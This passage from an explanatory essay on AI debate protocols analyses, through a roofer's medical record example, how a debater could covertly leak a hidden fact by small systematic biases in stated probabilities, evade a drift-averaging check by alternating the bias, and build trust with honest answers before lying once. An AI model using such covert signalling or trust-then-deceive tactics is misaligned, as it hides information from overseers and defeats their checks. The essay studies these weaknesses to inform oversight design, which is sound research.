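Alice could convince the judge by handing over the signed questions and answers, but that would reveal the record. Instead, she proves in zero knowledge that she has a record and a set of signed answers that together pass the check. A computer can run the check without consulting the physician, so the standard methods apply. The construction needs no second debater, and the judge's work grows only slowly with the length of the computation. Its security depends on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

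The physician still sees the questions, and everyone has to trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to keep the questions and the signing key private. This is reasonable for the roofer, since an occupational physician would read his record anyway. It is a much greater drawback if a large pool of raters supplies the human judgments.

The theorem also assumes that the physician always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose a real physician would call a borderline roofer fit one time in ten. If Alice could ask ten times and use only the answer she likes best, she would get a signed "fit" 65% of the time. The signer in the construction repeats its first answer, which prevents this unless Alice can rephrase the question or choose among several physicians.

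### What an honest debater can give away

So far Alice has tried to protect the record, but she might also want to leak part of it. The usual form of the information constraint does little to stop her, because it lets her messages depend on anything in the record. The strict form prevents her from passing on what she read there, but only because it doesn't let her use the record at all.

A message computed only from what the judge has seen can still disclose something, because the judge may be unable to do the computation. Suppose the transcript mentions an anonymous patient's age, home town and rare illness. Alice might work out his name using what she learned in training. A message naming him would have the form $c=f(h)$, as the strict rule requires, but $f$ would contain knowledge that the judge lacks. The rule allows this disclosure because it restricts only the inputs to $f$ and doesn't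 limit what a reader can learn from the output.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) studies debaters who pursue a hidden aim while still winning debates. Let $\Phi$ be Alice's chance of winning and $\Psi$ a measure of how well she achieves her hidden aim. Among the strategies that win often enough, she picks one that makes

$$\Phi+\lambda\Psi$$

as large as possible, where $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to the hidden aim. If many strategies win equally often, even a tiny $\lambda$ decides among them.

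The paper mainly considers a debater who wants to disclose a fact that the debate isn't about. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, she might choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. In the roofer's case, the fact could be whether he has been treated for depression. The paper measures disclosure by mutual information, the number of bits by which what the judge sees of the debate reduces uncertainty about the fact.

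A debater can disclose information without intending to. The paper shows this with a search problem, which carries over to the medical record. Suppose the record has two equally long parts, one psychiatric and one for everything else, and twelve of its entries would each prove that the roofer is fit. Nine of the twelve are in the psychiatric part if he has been treated for depression, and three are if he hasn't. Alice reads entries at random until she finds one of the twelve, and cites it. Either way, she is right that he is fit, and her search takes equally long on average. But if she cites a psychiatric entry, a judge who had put the chance that he was treated for depression at 50% should raise it to 75%.

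She can strengthen the signal by searching the psychiatric part 60% of the time if he has been treated and 40% of the time if not. The judge's confidence then rises to 82%. If she chooses which of the twelve entries to cite, she can reveal with certainty whether he has been treated. The protocol could require her to cite the first suitable entry, but its position still depends on the record.

### Small biases in a long debate

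The main theorems in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* concern the doubly-efficient protocol for raters who disagree. Alice and Bob both estimate the probability of each bit from samples, so Bob has to tolerate small differences between their estimates. Alice can use this tolerance to signal whether the roofer has been treated for depression, by adding a small amount $\Delta$ to every probability she states if he has and subtracting it if he hasn't.

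If $\Delta$ is less than $1/(16d)$, where $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$ as before, the bias changes her chance of winning against an honest Bob by less than 1.4 percentage points. For the most stable computations, with $K=1$, she can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400. Over $T$ steps, the information she discloses is at least a constant multiple of

$$h\cdot\min\{1,\;\Delta^2T\},$$

where $h$ is the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact. The theorem requires every step to be genuinely uncertain, with probabilities between 1% and 99%. (The paper's discussion section gives the growth as $\Delta T$ instead, but its proof supports $\Delta^2T$.)

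The square appears because the bias has to stand out from chance variation. If each bit is close to a coin toss, the bias changes the expected number of ones by $\Delta T$, while the standard deviation of the count is about $\sqrt{T}/2$. With $\Delta=1/2400$ and 5.76 million steps, the change is 2,400 and the standard deviation is about 1,200. Someone who knows the unbiased probabilities can then tell whether Alice was adding or subtracting the bias about 98% of the time.

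A human judge is unlikely to notice this, and in the version with cross-examination the judge reads only a small part of the transcript. Stored transcripts are a greater risk because someone with more time and computing power can analyse them later.

With a larger bias, Bob objects and Alice loses, but the objection can reveal the secret at once, because the judge settles it by looking at the exact probability she stated. If she estimates from 1,000 samples, an honest figure is a multiple of 0.001, so the judge can tell from 0.7003 that she added 0.0003 and from 0.6997 that she subtracted it. This works for Alice as long as she cares more about disclosing the secret than about losing one debate.

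The paper's remedy is to let Bob object to a persistent drift as well as to a single wrong probability. The judge averages Alice's errors over the last $W$ rounds, which cancels much of the random noise but leaves any constant bias. An Alice with a constant bias of at least $1/(d\sqrt W)$ wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice still wins at least three in five when the right answer is yes. For $K=1$ and $W=10{,}000$, the check reliably catches biases of 1/15,000 or more.

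With those numbers, the judge would need about 600 billion samples for the check, many of which could be human answers. The check also tests only for errors in one direction. Alice could add $\Delta$ in odd rounds and subtract it in even ones if the roofer has been treated, and do the reverse if he hasn't. Her errors would then cancel over any window with an even number of rounds, but a reader who knew the code could recover the fact just as easily as before. The paper claims only to limit the strategy it studies, not to make transcripts confidential.

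### True answers without an argument

Sometimes Alice can't show the judge why she is right, even when she has nothing to hide. Suppose she has learned from a million medical records to recognize people who will faint at heights. She is right that a particular roofer will, but she can't explain how she knows. Signed answers don't help, because a physician must read a record before vouching for it, and nobody can read Alice's reasons.

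Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018. A judge can check that a debater has followed a mechanical procedure, even one the judge doesn't fully understand. But much good reasoning uses concepts that nobody can formalize, and convincing the judge that such reasoning is sound "might prove to be impossible." They also noted that a debate follows a single line of argument. This works if the considerations add up, since Alice can state a total and Bob can dispute one item, but it may not if her judgment depends on how hundreds of small signs fit together.

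These cases may be common. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, probably because it has learned regularities in natural proteins. A system with this kind of advantage may often have no proof to show.

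Lechner and colleagues' own model makes the more optimistic assumption that every true answer has a winning argument. The debaters don't know in advance what will convince the judge and have to learn it from the verdicts. Even so, the paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters can learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes. Debate can therefore fail to bring out a true answer even when a convincing argument for it exists.

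Some researchers think this makes debate less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took that view of honest arguments that fail because they are unstable. It extends to knowledge that a debater can't support with an argument, because a judge can reject a true answer without accepting a false one. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), acknowledge that they haven't shown that debate brings out everything the debaters know. They hope that when it doesn't, the judge will at least remain uncertain instead of becoming confident of the wrong answer. If Alice knew that the roofer was fit but couldn't explain how she knew, an uncertain employer would keep him on the ground, so he would lose work but nobody would be at risk of falling.

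Alice knows that the roofer will faint, but Bob is defending the claim that he is fit. Bob can truthfully point to a clean accident history, normal blood pressure and good eyesight. Alice has no argument to counter this, so the judge has good reason to become confident in his fitness, and the roofer goes up the ladder. The employer could refuse everyone Alice warns about, even when she gives no explanation, but then a dishonest Alice could keep anyone off the roof.

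The loss therefore affects only usefulness if the judge can tell that the question is still open and has a safe option in the meantime. Neither condition is guaranteed. A model may also act on knowledge that no debate has revealed, because the judge rewards only what the debaters say.

Alice's best reply is to argue from her record of past predictions. If she correctly predicted 950 of 1,000 earlier cases, the judge can follow that argument without understanding her method. This works for roofers, because someone can later check who fainted, but not for questions whose answers nobody ever learns or for new cases that differ from the old ones. A dishonest Alice could also answer truthfully a thousand times to earn the judge's trust, then lie in the one case she cares about.
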